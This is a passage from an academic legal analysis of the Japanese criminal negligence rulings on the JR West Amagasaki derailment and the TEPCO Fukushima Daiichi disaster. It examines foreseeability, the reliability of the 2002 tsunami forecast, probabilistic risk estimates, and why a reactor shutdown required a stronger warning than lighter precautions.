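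Justice Onuki explained in his opinion why they did not get it. The law required hotels to have fire precautions because fires happen, and the hotel owners knew that theirs were deficient. At the Hotel New Japan, the law called for sprinklers or fire-resistant partitions, the upper floors had neither, and the fire authorities had repeatedly told the president to fix this. He could foresee that a fire would kill guests because he knew about these particular defects. The attorneys' formula about trains depends on no such defect. A train that goes fast enough will overturn on any curve, so the formula would be just as true of a curve with no defect. When prosecutors cited the Hotel New Japan case against Yamazaki, the Kobe District Court said that it only made the differences plainer.

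Okabe also points to a difference in scale. A hotel owner has to make one building safe, so requiring proper fire precautions there is not excessive, even if the owner foresaw the danger only vaguely. The attorneys' formula applied to every curve on the network at once.

The fire cases also did not make everyone connected with an unsafe building guilty. After a fire at a department store in Kumamoto, an appeal court convicted three people of professional negligence. The store had no fire plan and had held no drills, despite repeated warnings from the city's fire department, but the Supreme Court of Japan quashed the convictions.

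### How much foreseeability a precaution requires

Onuki concluded from the comparison that, in general, how foreseeable the harm must have been depends on the precaution the defendant allegedly failed to take. If the bare possibility that a driver might forget to brake were enough, JR West would have had to fit ATS to many curves at once, under threat of punishment. He thought this excessive when the law did not require it and most railways did not do it.

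This makes foreseeability a matter of degree. In Okabe's illustration, a court can impose a duty worth 20 points on a defendant with 20 points of foreseeability, but not a duty worth 60. Okabe thinks the presidents could foresee only that some train might some day derail on some curve, which supported a duty to fit ATS step by step. JR West was already doing this. The prosecution demanded that the presidents put one particular curve ahead of thousands of others, which required knowledge that set that curve apart.

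The image is also relevant to the unease theory. Matsumiya read the decision as a rejection of the theory. Okabe disagrees. Like the theory's defenders, he thinks it calls for only light precautions when the unease is faint, so in his view the Supreme Court was using the theory's method correctly. Maeda opposes the theory, but he also thinks courts should weigh foreseeability against the precaution, taking into account how serious the harm would be and how high a standard of care the public expects. Commenting on the TEPCO ruling, he adds that courts have long considered foreseeability and avoidance together in whatever way the facts of a case required. Scholars largely agree that courts weigh the two together, though they may disagree about what to call the method.

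It is less clear that the courts applied it fully in this case, partly because the burden depends on how one describes the precaution. ATS for the Amagasaki curve would have cost about a million yen. At the same price, equipping 2,000 curves would have cost roughly 2 billion, excluding any onboard equipment. That is a large sum, but in 1997 JR West committed 7.2 billion yen to installing ATS-P on a single main line, of which only about 10 million was for trackside equipment on the line's curves. After the crash, the company fitted ATS to 1,292 curves. The burden was therefore hardly impossible. Onuki's point survives in a narrower form. Most of the money would have gone to curves where no train was likely to overturn, and a criminal court should hesitate to require that spending of a company when the regulator had not.

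The gravity of the harm is a further difficulty. If it counts, as Maeda says, a crash that could kill a hundred people should justify precautions even if it is fairly unlikely. The Kobe court came close to saying this in Yamazaki's case. It defined risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and held that nobody analysing a railway's risks could neglect the possibility of a train overturning merely because it was improbable. But it applied this standard to JR West as a company. In judging Yamazaki, it gave most weight to probability and to whether anyone had identified the curve. The Supreme Court did not discuss the size of the possible disaster.

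### Does the ruling reward ignorance?

The courts counted it in the defendants' favour that nobody had calculated the overturning risk, even though Kunieda's formula had been in print since 1972. If JR West had applied it to its curves, Amagasaki would have stood out, since only two of the curves for which the Kobe court had comparable figures scored higher. A safety chief or president who had seen that result and done nothing would have been much easier to convict. The rulings seem open to the complaint that the law favours people who never look for dangers. It is hard to dismiss here, because the missing calculation would have protected the passengers.

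Maeda answers that failing to study a danger can itself be negligent, for a railway as well as for a nuclear operator, though perhaps to a lesser degree. But he would still judge that failure by what an ordinary transport operator would have noticed, taking account of past accidents. By that standard, JR West's executives were not negligent, because no other railway had made the calculation and no earlier crash had involved a passenger train overturning on a flat approach because the driver did not brake.

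This answer works well against a company that falls behind its competitors. If half of Japan's railways had been ranking their curves by overturning risk in 1996, an executive who had never asked for such a ranking could not have pleaded ignorance. The answer works much less well when a whole industry has neglected a danger, because every company can point to the others. Maeda's standard then leaves the remedy mostly to regulators, and in Japan the ministry acted only after the crash. The reasoning also depends heavily on similar earlier accidents, which rare disasters often lack.

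Onuki noted that JR West was fitting ATS to the line, and saw no sign that the presidents had knowingly put off the work at this curve or had any reason to avoid learning about the danger. This suggests that he might have judged executives differently if they had chosen not to ask because they feared the answer, although he did not say what would follow.

Prosecutors might have tested the objection more directly by alleging that Yamazaki or the presidents should have ordered a survey of the network's curves. They would have had to prove that a competent railway of the time would have made one, that the survey would have identified Amagasaki, and that JR West would have fitted ATS there before April 2005. The later figures make the second point plausible, and the low cost of the equipment supports the third. The first would have been very difficult to prove, because no railway in Japan had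 surveyed its curves in that way. In Yamazaki's case, the prosecutors did say in closing that he ought to have recognised the danger, but the Kobe District Court treated this as an opinion because they had alleged no separate facts to support it.

Nearly sixteen years after the crash, JR West called it an "organisational accident" and asked why the company had been unable to fit ATS to the curve sooner. The trials could consider that question only as it concerned each of four men, and the evidence showed that none of them had received the information that would have made the curve stand out. TEPCO, by contrast, had commissioned a calculation of the danger, and the executives on trial had to explain what they did about it.

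## TEPCO: a disputed earthquake forecast as a warning

In March 2008 an engineering firm affiliated with TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.707 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, almost 6 metres above the ground on which the main buildings of reactors 1 to 4 stood. The firm got this figure by simulating a large earthquake of 1896 as if it had occurred off the coast of Fukushima, where nobody had recorded an earthquake of that kind. It based that location on a government forecast that seismologists disagreed about. The criminal case therefore depended on how seriously the executives had to take a disputed scientific warning.

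### The 2002 forecast

The forecast came from the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, which the government set up under a 1995 law passed after the Kobe earthquake. According to an education ministry briefing, the aim was to make a single government body responsible for earthquake research. The education minister leads the organisation, and a committee of officials and academics evaluates the science. On 31 July 2002 the committee published the Long-Term Evaluation, which covers the seas along the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate slides under north-eastern Japan.

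Part of the forecast concerns tsunami earthquakes, in which the fault slips unusually slowly, so people on land may feel little shaking before a very large wave arrives. The committee counted three since 1600. They struck off Sanriku in the north in 1611, off Boso in the south in 1677, and off Sanriku again in 1896, when about 22,000 people died. None of the three struck off Fukushima, which lies between the two regions, but the committee concluded that a similar earthquake could occur anywhere in a strip about 800 km long beside the trench.

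Three earthquakes in 400 years is an average of one every 133 years. The committee assumed that the chance of an earthquake is the same every year, however long ago the last one was. The chance of at least one in t years is then 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the average interval. For t = 30 and T = 133, this is 1 − e^(−0.225), or about 20 per cent.

That is the chance for the whole strip. The fault that slipped in 1896 was about 200 km long, a quarter of the strip's length. If the earthquakes are equally likely everywhere along the strip, any 200 km stretch would have a quarter of them, or about one every 530 years. The formula gives 1 − e^(−30/530), or about 5.5 per cent in 30 years, which the committee rounded to 6 per cent.

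A chance of one in eighteen over 30 years is not remote for a nuclear plant. But the figure assumes that such earthquakes are equally likely anywhere along the trench, and none of the three had occurred off Fukushima. The committee briefly explained that it treated them as possible anywhere because there were too few examples to conclude that they happen only off Sanriku, and because the plate boundary near the trench has the same structure throughout. In a preface, it warned that the probabilities contained errors because data were scarce, and that anyone using them for disaster planning should take this into account.

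### From the forecast to 15.7 metres

In August 2002, soon after the forecast came out, the nuclear regulator asked whether TEPCO's plants were safe. TEPCO's civil engineering group, which assessed tsunami heights, replied that they were safe according to a method the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published that February, and that no tsunami earthquake was on record off Fukushima. It proposed to address the forecast through research on probabilities. The Tokyo High Court recounts that one of the group also emailed a member of the forecasting subcommittee to ask the reasons for the forecast. The member answered only that opinion had been divided and that the subcommittee had settled on "anywhere".

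The forecast became a practical problem in 2006, when the Nuclear Safety Commission revised its design guidelines. Plants now had to withstand any tsunami that one could reasonably assume might occur during their working life, even an extremely rare one. The regulator asked companies to reassess their existing reactors. In January 2008, TEPCO's civil engineering group commissioned a calculation of what the forecast would mean for Fukushima Daiichi.

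The affiliated firm took a standard model of the 1896 earthquake, moved it along the trench to the sea between Miyagi and Boso, and ran it many times, slightly varying the position and fault characteristics. Following the Society's method, it kept the variant that produced the highest water at the plant, which reached 15.707 metres on the southern side of the site. TEPCO's previous highest estimate had been 5.7 metres. In April the firm added that if TEPCO built a vertical wall around the main buildings, the water striking it could rise to nearly 20 metres.

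### What each executive heard

Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, was the first of the three executives to be briefed on the forecast. On 10 June 2008, the manager responsible for nuclear equipment and members of the civil engineering group gave him the 15.7-metre result and told him that TEPCO would have to decide how to explain the unfinished defences when it submitted its safety review, then due in June 2009. The courts found no evidence that any of the three executives knew the details of the forecast before that day.

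They told Muto that the forecast was unreliable, because the committee had given no clear basis for drawing the zone as it did. But they also thought TEPCO had to use it, because an expert involved in the government's review of the plants wanted it included. Muto asked them to explain the probability estimates in more detail and to study possible defences.

They met again on 31 July. Staff reported that an offshore breakwater would cost tens of billions of yen, take at least four years, and lower the water by only 1 or 2 metres at the seawater pumps, which stood at the 4-metre level. Muto decided that TEPCO would complete the safety review using the existing method. Meanwhile, it would ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study how to treat tsunami earthquakes off the Pacific coast. TEPCO would then build whatever defences the study showed were needed. He told staff to check this plan with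 outside experts.

Ichiro Takekuro, who headed the nuclear division in 2008, learned of the plan from Muto in early August and did not object. At a meeting on 11 February 2009, he heard the equipment manager remark that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres was possible. He asked for an explanation, and in April or May the manager gave him the 15.7-metre figure and reasons to doubt it. The manager added that leading scholars had approved the plan to consult the Society, whose study would take several years. Takekuro told him to prepare the necessary defences once the study's outcome was becoming clear.

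Tsunehisa Katsumata, president until June 2008 and then chairman, also attended the February meeting and heard the remark about a 14-metre wave. The courts could not establish that he knew more than that. Nobody had explained the basis for the figure to him. The appointed attorneys argued that a chairman who heard of such a wave should have asked about it. The courts answered that in a company the size of TEPCO, he could normally rely on the responsible department to study it and report.

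The attorneys also tried to show that the company had decided earlier to act on the forecast. A manager had told prosecutors that a meeting in February 2008 approved using it in the safety review, and a slide for that meeting proposed raising the assumed tsunami to "7.7 metres or more". If the courts had believed him, Muto's decision in July would have looked like a retreat from an existing policy. The courts did not believe him because notes of the meeting mention no discussion of tsunamis, TEPCO had only just ordered the calculation, and in May an employee told other power companies that TEPCO had not yet decided what to do.

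### Was consulting the engineers reasonable?

The High Court found Muto's decision far from unreasonable, although commissioning a study can be a way to postpone acting on an awkward warning, and the attorneys stressed that TEPCO began no defences against a tsunami above 10 metres. In the months after the decision, TEPCO's staff explained the plan to outside experts and other power companies, and none of them objected in the end. TEPCO also looked for further evidence. It modelled an earthquake of the year 869, known from sand that its tsunami had left inland, and calculated a tsunami height of about 9 metres at the plant. It then surveyed the Fukushima coast for similar deposits.

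In August 2008 the affiliated firm repeated its calculation using the 1677 Boso earthquake instead of the 1896 one. The staff had told Muto that this might lower the estimate, and it did, but only to 13.552 metres. Both models put water over the 10-metre ground if a tsunami earthquake could strike off Fukushima at all, so the choice between them affected the height of the defences more than the need for them. In December a seismologist who had taken part in the forecast told TEPCO that it would need positive evidence to justify not acting on the forecast.

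The attorneys argued that the Society had in effect settled on the 1677 model for the sea off Fukushima by December 2010, and that executives who had followed its work would have known this. The High Court replied that the study was not finished. The affiliated firm had also needed to simplify the model because the Society had not yet agreed how to treat earthquakes that slip more in some places than in others, which was still undecided at its meeting on 2 March 2011. There was no evidence that anyone had given Muto the 13.552-metre figure or told him about the Society's progress. The court said that requiring the executives to find out more would amount to asking TEPCO to turn the forecast into a usable tsunami estimate before the experts had.

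That answer is fair if the executives had to know the right height before they could act. It is less convincing if they only had to know that the water might rise above ground level, although the High Court thought the evidence for that was inadequate too.

### How likely was water above 10 metres?

The 15.707-metre figure was the worst of many simulated cases, and the calculation did not show how likely it was. TEPCO had separate estimates of likelihood from tsunami hazard analysis, which combines many possible earthquakes, each with its own frequency, to estimate the yearly chance that water will exceed a given height. Where experts disagree, analysts calculate a result for each view and weight it by how much support that view has.

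| Estimate | Part of the plant | Yearly chance of water above 10 m | Weight on tsunami earthquakes off Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2004 | Reactors 1 to 4 | Slightly below 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 |
| Briefing to Muto, June 2008 | Reactor 6 | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 0.6 |
| March 2011, delivered after the disaster | Reactor 4 | Slightly below 1 in 10,000 | 0.6 |

The weights came from surveys that the Society's tsunami subcommittee ran in 2004 and 2009. In 2004 the five seismologists who replied gave an average weight of 0.62 to the view that tsunami earthquakes could occur anywhere along the trench, while the average among all respondents was 0.41. In 2009 eleven experts gave this view 0.65, although about half of that went to a version with weaker earthquakes in the south.

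The specialists who knew most about the question leaned slightly towards the forecast. The High Court thought this proved little because the answers varied widely, respondents had not all understood the questions in the same way, and the survey did not follow the procedures that American seismologists had developed for measuring opinion across a whole field. These are good reasons not to call the forecast the consensus, but an average of 0.62 from five seismologists also suggests that it was not a fringe view.

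The estimates are much lower than the forecast would suggest. The forecast put the frequency of an earthquake on the nearest stretch at once in 530 years. Even if that probability is halved to allow for the sceptics, such an earthquake would be about a hundred times as likely as the flood in the 2004 estimate. The analysts must have assumed either that most such earthquakes would not flood the 10-metre ground or that the earthquakes were much rarer than the forecast implied. The court did not explore in its judgment which assumption they made.

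It does compare the 2004 estimate with safety targets that a Nuclear Safety Commission panel proposed in April 2006. The targets allowed serious damage to a reactor core about once in 10,000 years, and failure of the containment, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material, about once in 100,000 years. The 2004 figure was slightly below both, so the High Court considered the danger roughly within the accepted range.

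This comparison is weaker than it looks, because such targets normally cover accidents from every cause, and the court accepted that water above 10 metres could lead directly to core damage and loss of containment. On the 2004 figure, tsunamis alone would have accounted for nearly all the risk of containment failure that the target allowed. The range in Muto's briefing was above the containment target, though it was for reactor 6, whose buildings stood at 13 metres. The High Court did not compare that range with the targets, and the attorneys had based their own argument on the 2004 figure.

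The court added that, since the executives had no duty to accept the forecast, estimates derived from it could not create a duty either. That seems to count the doubt about the forecast twice, because the analysts had already given half the weight to experts who rejected it. The court's objection that the method was still immature was stronger. The Society completed its report on the method in March 2009 and called it an interim summary. An estimate from an immature method is weak evidence of either safety or danger, but the prosecution needed the estimate more than the defence did because it had the burden of proof.

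### Why the courts found no realistic possibility

The Tokyo District Court had required grounds reliable and specific enough to make a tsunami above 10 metres reasonably predictable. The High Court asked whether the available information would have led people running the plant to recognise such a tsunami as a "realistic possibility". It acknowledged that the forecast came from a government body with many experts, carried too much weight to ignore, and deserved careful study by a nuclear operator. It still held that the prosecution had not proved that the forecast met this test.

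The High Court first noted that the committee had given little explanation for its forecast. Two seismologists involved in the forecast testified that members had in mind a 1980 paper about slow earthquakes clustering near the trench, but the committee did not cite it. One of the two had chaired the subcommittee that prepared the forecast (Kunihiko Shimazaki, according to the committee's activity report of February 2003). Other experts told the trial court that the sea floor differs between north and south, particularly in the wedge of sediment at the plate boundary, which many seismologists linked to tsunami earthquakes. One said that treating the whole trench as a single zone was a crude argument. The High Court concluded that the committee had included the sea off Fukushima because it could not rule out an earthquake there, and that it had no positive evidence that one was likely.

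In March 2003 the committee also graded the reliability of its own forecast, on a scale from A (high) to D (low). It gave the size of the expected earthquake an A, but gave both the location and the probability a C, meaning "somewhat low". The High Court said that readers would take the two Cs together to mean that the forecast's overall reliability was quite low.

The definitions of the grades support the prosecution more than the letter does. In its March 2009 revision, the committee explained that a C for location can mean that a similar earthquake is expected somewhere in the zone, but that past data are too few to identify where. The attorneys argued that this casts no doubt on the zone itself, and the wording supports them. Both Cs also reflect the same shortage of past earthquakes, so they are not two independent reasons for doubt. The committee also warned that the grade for probability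 measures how sure it is of the figure, not how imminent the earthquake is, and that new findings could change the figure considerably. The true probability could therefore have been higher or lower. A C still does not indicate strong evidence, but Takekuro, who heard only that the forecast had the second-lowest grade, would have got an incomplete idea of what that meant.

The conflict with the Society of Civil Engineers was harder for the prosecution to explain. The Society's method, the only established one for estimating tsunamis at nuclear plants, started from past earthquakes whose waves had left reliable traces. It placed model earthquakes off Sanriku and Boso but none along the trench off Fukushima. The two publications appeared less than six months apart, and some of the same experts had worked on both. The High Court considered the 2008 tsunami calculation a mix of two incompatible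 approaches, because it put an earthquake where the Society had put none and then applied the Society's technique for finding the worst case. That technique was designed for a different kind of uncertainty than whether an earthquake could happen there at all.

But the Society had left the area blank because it lacked data, and the High Court accepted that this did not mean an earthquake there was impossible. The Society also told users to consider earthquakes near the plate boundary whose future occurrence "cannot be ruled out". The court described the forecast in similar terms. It distinguished the two by reading the Society's phrase, in light of the rest of the document, as referring to earthquakes that past events made fairly certain. The engineers may have meant this, but it sets a higher bar than the words suggest. Justice Koichi Kusano of the Supreme Court, in a separate opinion, described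 the 2008 calculation as a correct application of the Society's method to the forecast.

Finally, hardly any institution had planned for what the forecast implied. In 2006 the government's Central Disaster Prevention Council limited its planning to large earthquakes that had struck repeatedly, which excluded earthquakes off Fukushima. Fukushima and Ibaraki prefectures left the forecast out of their tsunami maps. The nuclear regulator filed the 2009 revision as "reference information", a category that did not call for a new safety assessment. Tohoku Electric did not use the forecast when it reviewed its Onagawa plant, and a government safety agency approved the result. Japan Atomic Power did take some precautions at its Tokai No. 2 plant. The attorneys said these followed the forecast, but the trial court said they were based on treating north and south separately.

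This resembles the evidence about other railways in the JR West case, but it is less persuasive here. The attorneys replied that disaster planning for the general public is a different task from protecting a reactor, and that the regulator had gone along with TEPCO. The High Court found nothing in the council's records to suggest that the council had left the forecast out because its task was different. As for the regulator, TEPCO did not report the 15.707-metre result to the government until 7 March 2011, so the regulator's silence cannot show that it had considered the number and found it harmless.

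### Who decides whether a warning is reliable?

The attorneys objected to how the courts had approached the forecast. The state had created an expert body to evaluate earthquakes without regard to the cost of precautions. They argued that a court should treat that body's conclusion as reliable unless something specific discredited it. They added that reliability is a scientific question, and that the trial court was wrong to ask what society at the time, as reflected in its regulations, considered safe enough.

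The High Court replied that a criminal court cannot presume that an official forecast is reliable, because the defendants would then have to disprove it. The court also denied calling the experts untrustworthy. It used "reliability" to mean whether the forecast had enough evidence behind it to oblige someone to foresee the result or face punishment, and it rejected the idea that science could settle that question.

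Maeda agrees, and his reason is clearer than the court's. Scientific findings alone cannot determine how probable an accident must be before the law can require a precaution. The answer also depends on the burden the precaution would place on other people, such as those who rely on the plant's electricity. He thinks a rule requiring a plant to stop whenever any expert sees some danger would be plainly wrong. In his commentary on the Supreme Court's ruling, he adds that courts have to look for a standard the public as a whole can accept, so they cannot simply do as the attorneys proposed and adopt a wish for absolute safety.

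Maeda is right that the threshold is a legal matter. But the attorneys also had a point, because the likelihood of the earthquake and the quality of the evidence for it are scientific questions, even if the law decides what follows from the answers. The courts mixed the legal and scientific questions. The dispute about the sediment wedge is scientific. The prefectures' maps are weak evidence about the science, though they help show what a reasonable person outside seismology would have believed. The High Court treated all of this as a matter of "reliability", which made it hard to tell whether it thought the earthquake was improbable or only that the evidence was too weak for a conviction.

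The disaster did not settle the scientific dispute either. The forecast was for an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2, confined to the strip beside the trench. The 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0 and broke several zones at once, including part of that strip. The forecasting body's secretariat later conceded, in a briefing on the revised forecast, that its method had been unable to predict the 2011 earthquake. The attorneys pointed out that the committee kept the "anywhere" zone in its 2019 revision. The High Court noted that the committee still described the mechanism of tsunami earthquakes as poorly understood in that revision, and that later agreement could not show how strong the evidence had been before 2011.

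### How closely the Supreme Court looked

The Supreme Court's Second Petty Bench first found that the attorneys' arguments were not valid grounds for a final appeal, because they alleged only factual mistakes and ordinary legal errors. It then considered foreseeability on its own initiative, in a little over a page.

The justices asked whether the High Court's finding was irrational, without weighing the seismology afresh, and concluded that it was difficult to call it irrational. They referred to the lack of positive support for the "anywhere" claim, the committee's own low grades, and evidence that regulators and local governments had not fully adopted the forecast. They said only that nothing appeared to cast doubt on the credibility of that evidence.

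The Japan Times (2025) reported that the court had backed the lower courts' decisions "that the accident was unpredictable". The ruling is narrower than that. It concerned only what the prosecution had proved and leaves open whether the justices would have reached the same finding themselves. The justices also accepted that the warning had to be strong enough to justify shutting the plant down, since the courts considered a shutdown the only precaution that could have prevented the disaster.

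## TEPCO: why shutting the plant down required a stronger warning

The charge against the TEPCO executives did not specify which protective measures they should have taken, and the prosecution's case came to depend on a single measure, stopping the reactors by early March 2011. This greatly influenced the outcome, because the courts required a stronger warning for a shutdown than for a lighter precaution. The trial court never ruled on how strong a warning would have obliged TEPCO to build a seawall.

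### How the case came down to a shutdown

According to the Tokyo High Court's judgment, the appointed attorneys listed four ways TEPCO could have protected the plant against flooding. It could have built a sea wall to keep water off the site, put barriers across openings in the buildings, fitted watertight doors to the rooms holding vital equipment, and kept spare pumping and cooling equipment on high ground. The attorneys argued that the executives should have ordered all four and stopped the plant until the work was finished.

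The attorneys argued that TEPCO should have kept the plant shut until its tsunami defences were finished, however long that took. At the pre-trial stage, they said they did not intend to argue that TEPCO could have prevented the accident by completing the defences in time. Muto first heard of the 2008 tsunami calculation 33 months before the disaster, and his staff thought that an offshore breakwater alone would take at least four years. The trial court concluded that a shutdown was the only precaution at issue.

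Lawyers for the Fukushima residents who filed the original complaint had argued differently. In a March 2013 submission to prosecutors, Hiroyuki Kawai, Yukio Yasuda and Yuichi Kaido listed a series of measures that they said would together have prevented the accident. They added that if some proved impossible, the rest would have been enough. These two claims are hard to reconcile. A shutdown was easier to defend because it did not require proof of how well a wall would have worked.

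Reactors 1 to 3 stopped automatically when the earthquake struck, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor stops, and the tsunami disabled the cooling. Stopping the reactors a few days earlier would have reduced the heat, but the fuel would still have needed cooling. The attorneys said that, to be certain of avoiding the accident, TEPCO would also have had to keep the pressure vessels, which hold the fuel, full of water. The trial court thought this idea came from knowledge gained after the disaster and would have been technically difficult to carry out at the time.

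### Why stopping the plant required more evidence

The courts applied the sliding scale that Justice Onuki had described in the JR West case, under which harm must be more foreseeable before the law requires a more burdensome precaution. *Questions Raised by the Case of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power* (Tanii, 2024) illustrates this with drivers and surgeons. Both know they might injure someone, so the law requires them to be careful, but it does not require them to give up driving or operating, because then nobody could drive or have surgery.

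The High Court considered a shutdown a heavy precaution mainly because of its effect on the power supply. TEPCO had a legal duty to supply electricity, and the court said stopping the plant could make the supply less reliable for some time, which might endanger people's lives. TEPCO therefore could not stop the plant for vague reasons.

Power cuts can kill, but the court did little to show that losing this plant's electricity would have been dangerous. It said only that the plant produced "a certain share" of TEPCO's electricity, and did not estimate the effects of losing that share. The attorneys complained that the trial court had relied on the duty to supply power in similarly general terms. An earthquake in July 2007 had already stopped every reactor at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant for a long time. That suggests the company could manage without a whole plant, although the earlier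 shutdown also left it with less spare capacity.

The trial court added that, with no accident and no government order, TEPCO would have had to convince its own staff, local governments, the authorities and Tohoku Electric that a long shutdown was necessary. The attorneys replied that nothing would have prevented a shutdown once TEPCO's managers had decided on one, and that the court was exaggerating the difficulty of something the managers had never tried. It seems odd to count the need to explain a safety decision as a reason against making it. The court's point is more persuasive as a comment on the evidence. Outsiders would have asked why TEPCO believed the forecast, and TEPCO's own specialists had told Muto that it was unreliable.

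No regulator, outside expert or other power company had told TEPCO to stop the plant. Tohoku Electric and Japan Atomic Power kept their plants running, and the safety review that began in 2006 left existing operating permits in force. But Kaido, one of the residents' lawyers, argued in slides for a public meeting in January 2019 that TEPCO had to stop the reactors by December 2010 at the latest. The lack of a warning from the regulator is weak evidence against this, since TEPCO had not yet reported the calculation.

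The possible harm should count in favor of shutting the plant down. The trial court accepted that a nuclear accident could be devastating, but warned against giving this too much weight. It said that if operators had to guard against every conceivable tsunami, nobody could run a nuclear plant, even though the law allows plants to operate. The court concluded that the regulations and guidelines of the time required protection from natural disasters that could reasonably be predicted, but did not require certainty that radioactive material would never escape.

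This is a good answer to anyone who demands absolute safety, as the attorneys sometimes did. It is weaker against their narrower claim, which concerned one tsunami that TEPCO had calculated from a government forecast. To judge that claim, the court still had to decide how much a disaster of this size should lower the probability needed to justify a shutdown. The courts never said clearly how much the disaster's size had counted in the prosecution's favour.

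### Whether walls and watertight doors would have worked

The High Court regarded the shutdown as the main issue, but it also considered the four defences on the attorneys' list. It found no proof that these defences would have prevented the accident, because the 2011 tsunami differed greatly from the one TEPCO had calculated.

In the 2008 calculation, the water came onto the site mainly from the south. To keep it out, TEPCO would have needed a wall on the southern side with its top 17.5 to 22 metres above the reference level, but none between the sea and reactors 1 to 4. The large wave that arrived about 50 minutes after the earthquake came from the east. It passed over the breakwater and flooded all the ground at 4 and 10 metres, mostly reaching a height of about 11.5 to 15.5 metres. When TEPCO's engineers later modelled this tsunami, they found that keeping it out would also have required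 a wall in front of the reactors, and that the top of part of the southern wall would have had to be at about 24 metres instead of 17.5.

Watertight doors had a similar problem because engineers design them for the depth and force of water they expect. According to an investigation report used at the trial, the tsunami calculated in 2008 would have been about 1 metre deep at the main points of the turbine buildings of reactors 1 to 3, even without a wall. The 2011 tsunami would have been roughly 4 to 5 metres deep or more there, even behind a wall built to that calculation. Still water 4 or 5 metres deep presses on the foot of a door four or five times as hard as water 1 metre deep, and the doors would also have had to withstand the moving wave and its debris.

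Before it commissioned the calculation, TEPCO had considered making some equipment watertight. In October 2006 the regulator told power companies to study what would happen if a higher-than-expected tsunami disabled their emergency seawater pumps. TEPCO replied in April 2007 that it would look into making the pump motors watertight. After the July 2007 earthquake, it moved staff to earthquake protection, and the study made little progress. TEPCO also considered an offshore breakwater, but some people warned that it would direct the force of the wave at neighbouring areas. The attorneys did not argue that TEPCO should have protected the plant by putting neighbouring areas at greater risk.

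The attorneys argued in closing at the trial that all four defences together would have prevented the accident, citing a witness who said this was physically possible. A simulation also suggested that a wall in the best position would have kept out much of the water. The High Court called the argument hindsight because it depended on information about the 2011 earthquake that nobody had beforehand. A designer working in 2008 would have had no reason to put the highest defences where they turned out to be needed. The court added that the law cannot require people to prevent a danger greater than the one they could foresee.

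That principle is sound, and it is a fairly convincing reason to reject the argument based on the sea wall. It is less clear whether the principle also rules out the other tsunami defences. Tanii thinks watertight buildings should still be considered, and notes that a civil court accepted them as a precaution in the shareholders' case. On appeal, the attorneys said that TEPCO could have completed most of the work except the sea wall fairly quickly, starting with the easiest parts, but had not begun any of it. The High Court answered that the attorneys had not shown which measure would have interrupted which step towards the accident, or which deaths and injuries it would have prevented.

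Spare equipment on high ground seems the most promising of the four defences, because it would have been useful whichever direction the wave came from. The court said little about it separately, except that it might not have been necessary if the other three had been in place. Staff would have had to bring the equipment into use on a site damaged by an earthquake and covered in debris, which would have required training and planning. In a more general remark, the court found no proof that the knowledge needed for this existed before 2011.

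Prosecutors had already declined to charge the executives, partly because they thought any precaution would probably have failed. In a February 2015 petition to the commission, the residents' lawyers called this "fatalism" because it excused TEPCO for doing nothing on the ground that nothing would have worked. They had a point, because a company that makes no preparations leaves no evidence of how well preparations would have worked. But under Article 211 the prosecution still had to prove that a precaution would have saved the victims.

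### Is it negligent to run an unprotected plant?

On appeal, the attorneys also argued that a warning strong enough to require a wall was strong enough to require a shutdown. They said that running a plant without the defences it ought to have is an impermissible risk, so the operator must shut it down until the defences are ready.

A driver who has good reason to get doubtful brakes repaired usually also has good reason not to drive until then, because leaving a car at home for a few days is usually a minor inconvenience. When stopping is much more disruptive, the evidence may be strong enough to justify the repair but not to justify stopping in the meantime.

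Muto's briefing put the yearly chance of water above 10 metres at reactor 6 between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. If building defences took four years, the chance of such a tsunami during the work would be between 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 2,500. If the defences were then used for 40 years, the chance over that period would be ten times as high. So the same yearly risk is a much stronger reason for building a wall than for closing the plant during construction. A chance of 1 in 2,500 may still be too high when the result could be a nuclear disaster, but even if the wall is needed, that chance has to be weighed against the consequences of closing the plant.

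The High Court did not answer the attorneys in these terms. It replied mainly that they themselves had made the shutdown the central issue before the trial began. That explains why the trial court concentrated on a shutdown, but not why a shutdown required a stronger warning. The court relied on the sliding scale to justify that requirement.

Some scholars would not allow nuclear operators to take any such risk. Maeda quotes Takuto Yasuda, who writes that criminal law recognises no permitted risk for a plant that could cause irreparable harm, and that a company may run one only if it can ensure zero risk. Taken literally, this would have required TEPCO to stop the plant even without the forecast, because no operator can ensure zero risk. Maeda notes that Yasuda does not entirely reject weighing risks against benefits. Yasuda also makes the more moderate claim that courts could never limit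 a nuclear operator's duties to those that leave the business profitable, which is easier to accept.

The High Court also objected that the attorneys wanted TEPCO to stop the plant during work that would not have prevented the accident. Stopping the reactors could have protected people whatever TEPCO was building, but only if the work happened to be unfinished on 11 March. If TEPCO had finished defences based on the 2008 calculation and restarted the reactors in February 2011, the tsunami would probably still have caused the accident, on the court's findings.

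Under the sliding scale, executives who put off lighter precautions could become harder to convict. In mid-2008, TEPCO could still have started on such precautions. By early 2011 there was no time left for most of them, so the attorneys had to argue that it should have shut the plant down, which required a stronger warning. Prosecutors can avoid this problem by charging the earlier delay, but then they must prove that the lighter precaution would have worked. The High Court's findings about the walls and doors would have made that very difficult.

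### Justice Kusano's alternative

Supreme Court Justice Koichi Kusano agreed with the acquittals, but suggested in a separate opinion that the executives might have been negligent in another way. He thought TEPCO should have reported the 2008 calculation to the government promptly.

Kusano accepted that the prosecution had not proved a duty to shut the plant down. A shutdown would have affected national energy policy and people's daily lives. To order one themselves, the executives would have needed to foresee a tsunami likely enough that they could justify the decision to TEPCO's stakeholders, and they could not have foreseen one.

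However, the government could also stop the reactors. Under the Electricity Business Act, the economy minister could order a power company to repair or alter equipment that did not meet technical standards, or to stop using it temporarily. Kusano reasoned that the government could therefore get defences built even if the executives did not order them. The government needed the relevant information to do this, so the executives' most urgent responsibility was to pass it on.

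He thought TEPCO had to report the calculation, for three reasons. The calculation used an official forecast that deserved serious attention although experts disagreed about it. The regulator had told TEPCO in 2006 to reassess its plants and report the results. And a tsunami of 15.7 metres could have done great damage to the site. TEPCO received the figure by April 2008 but did not report it until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

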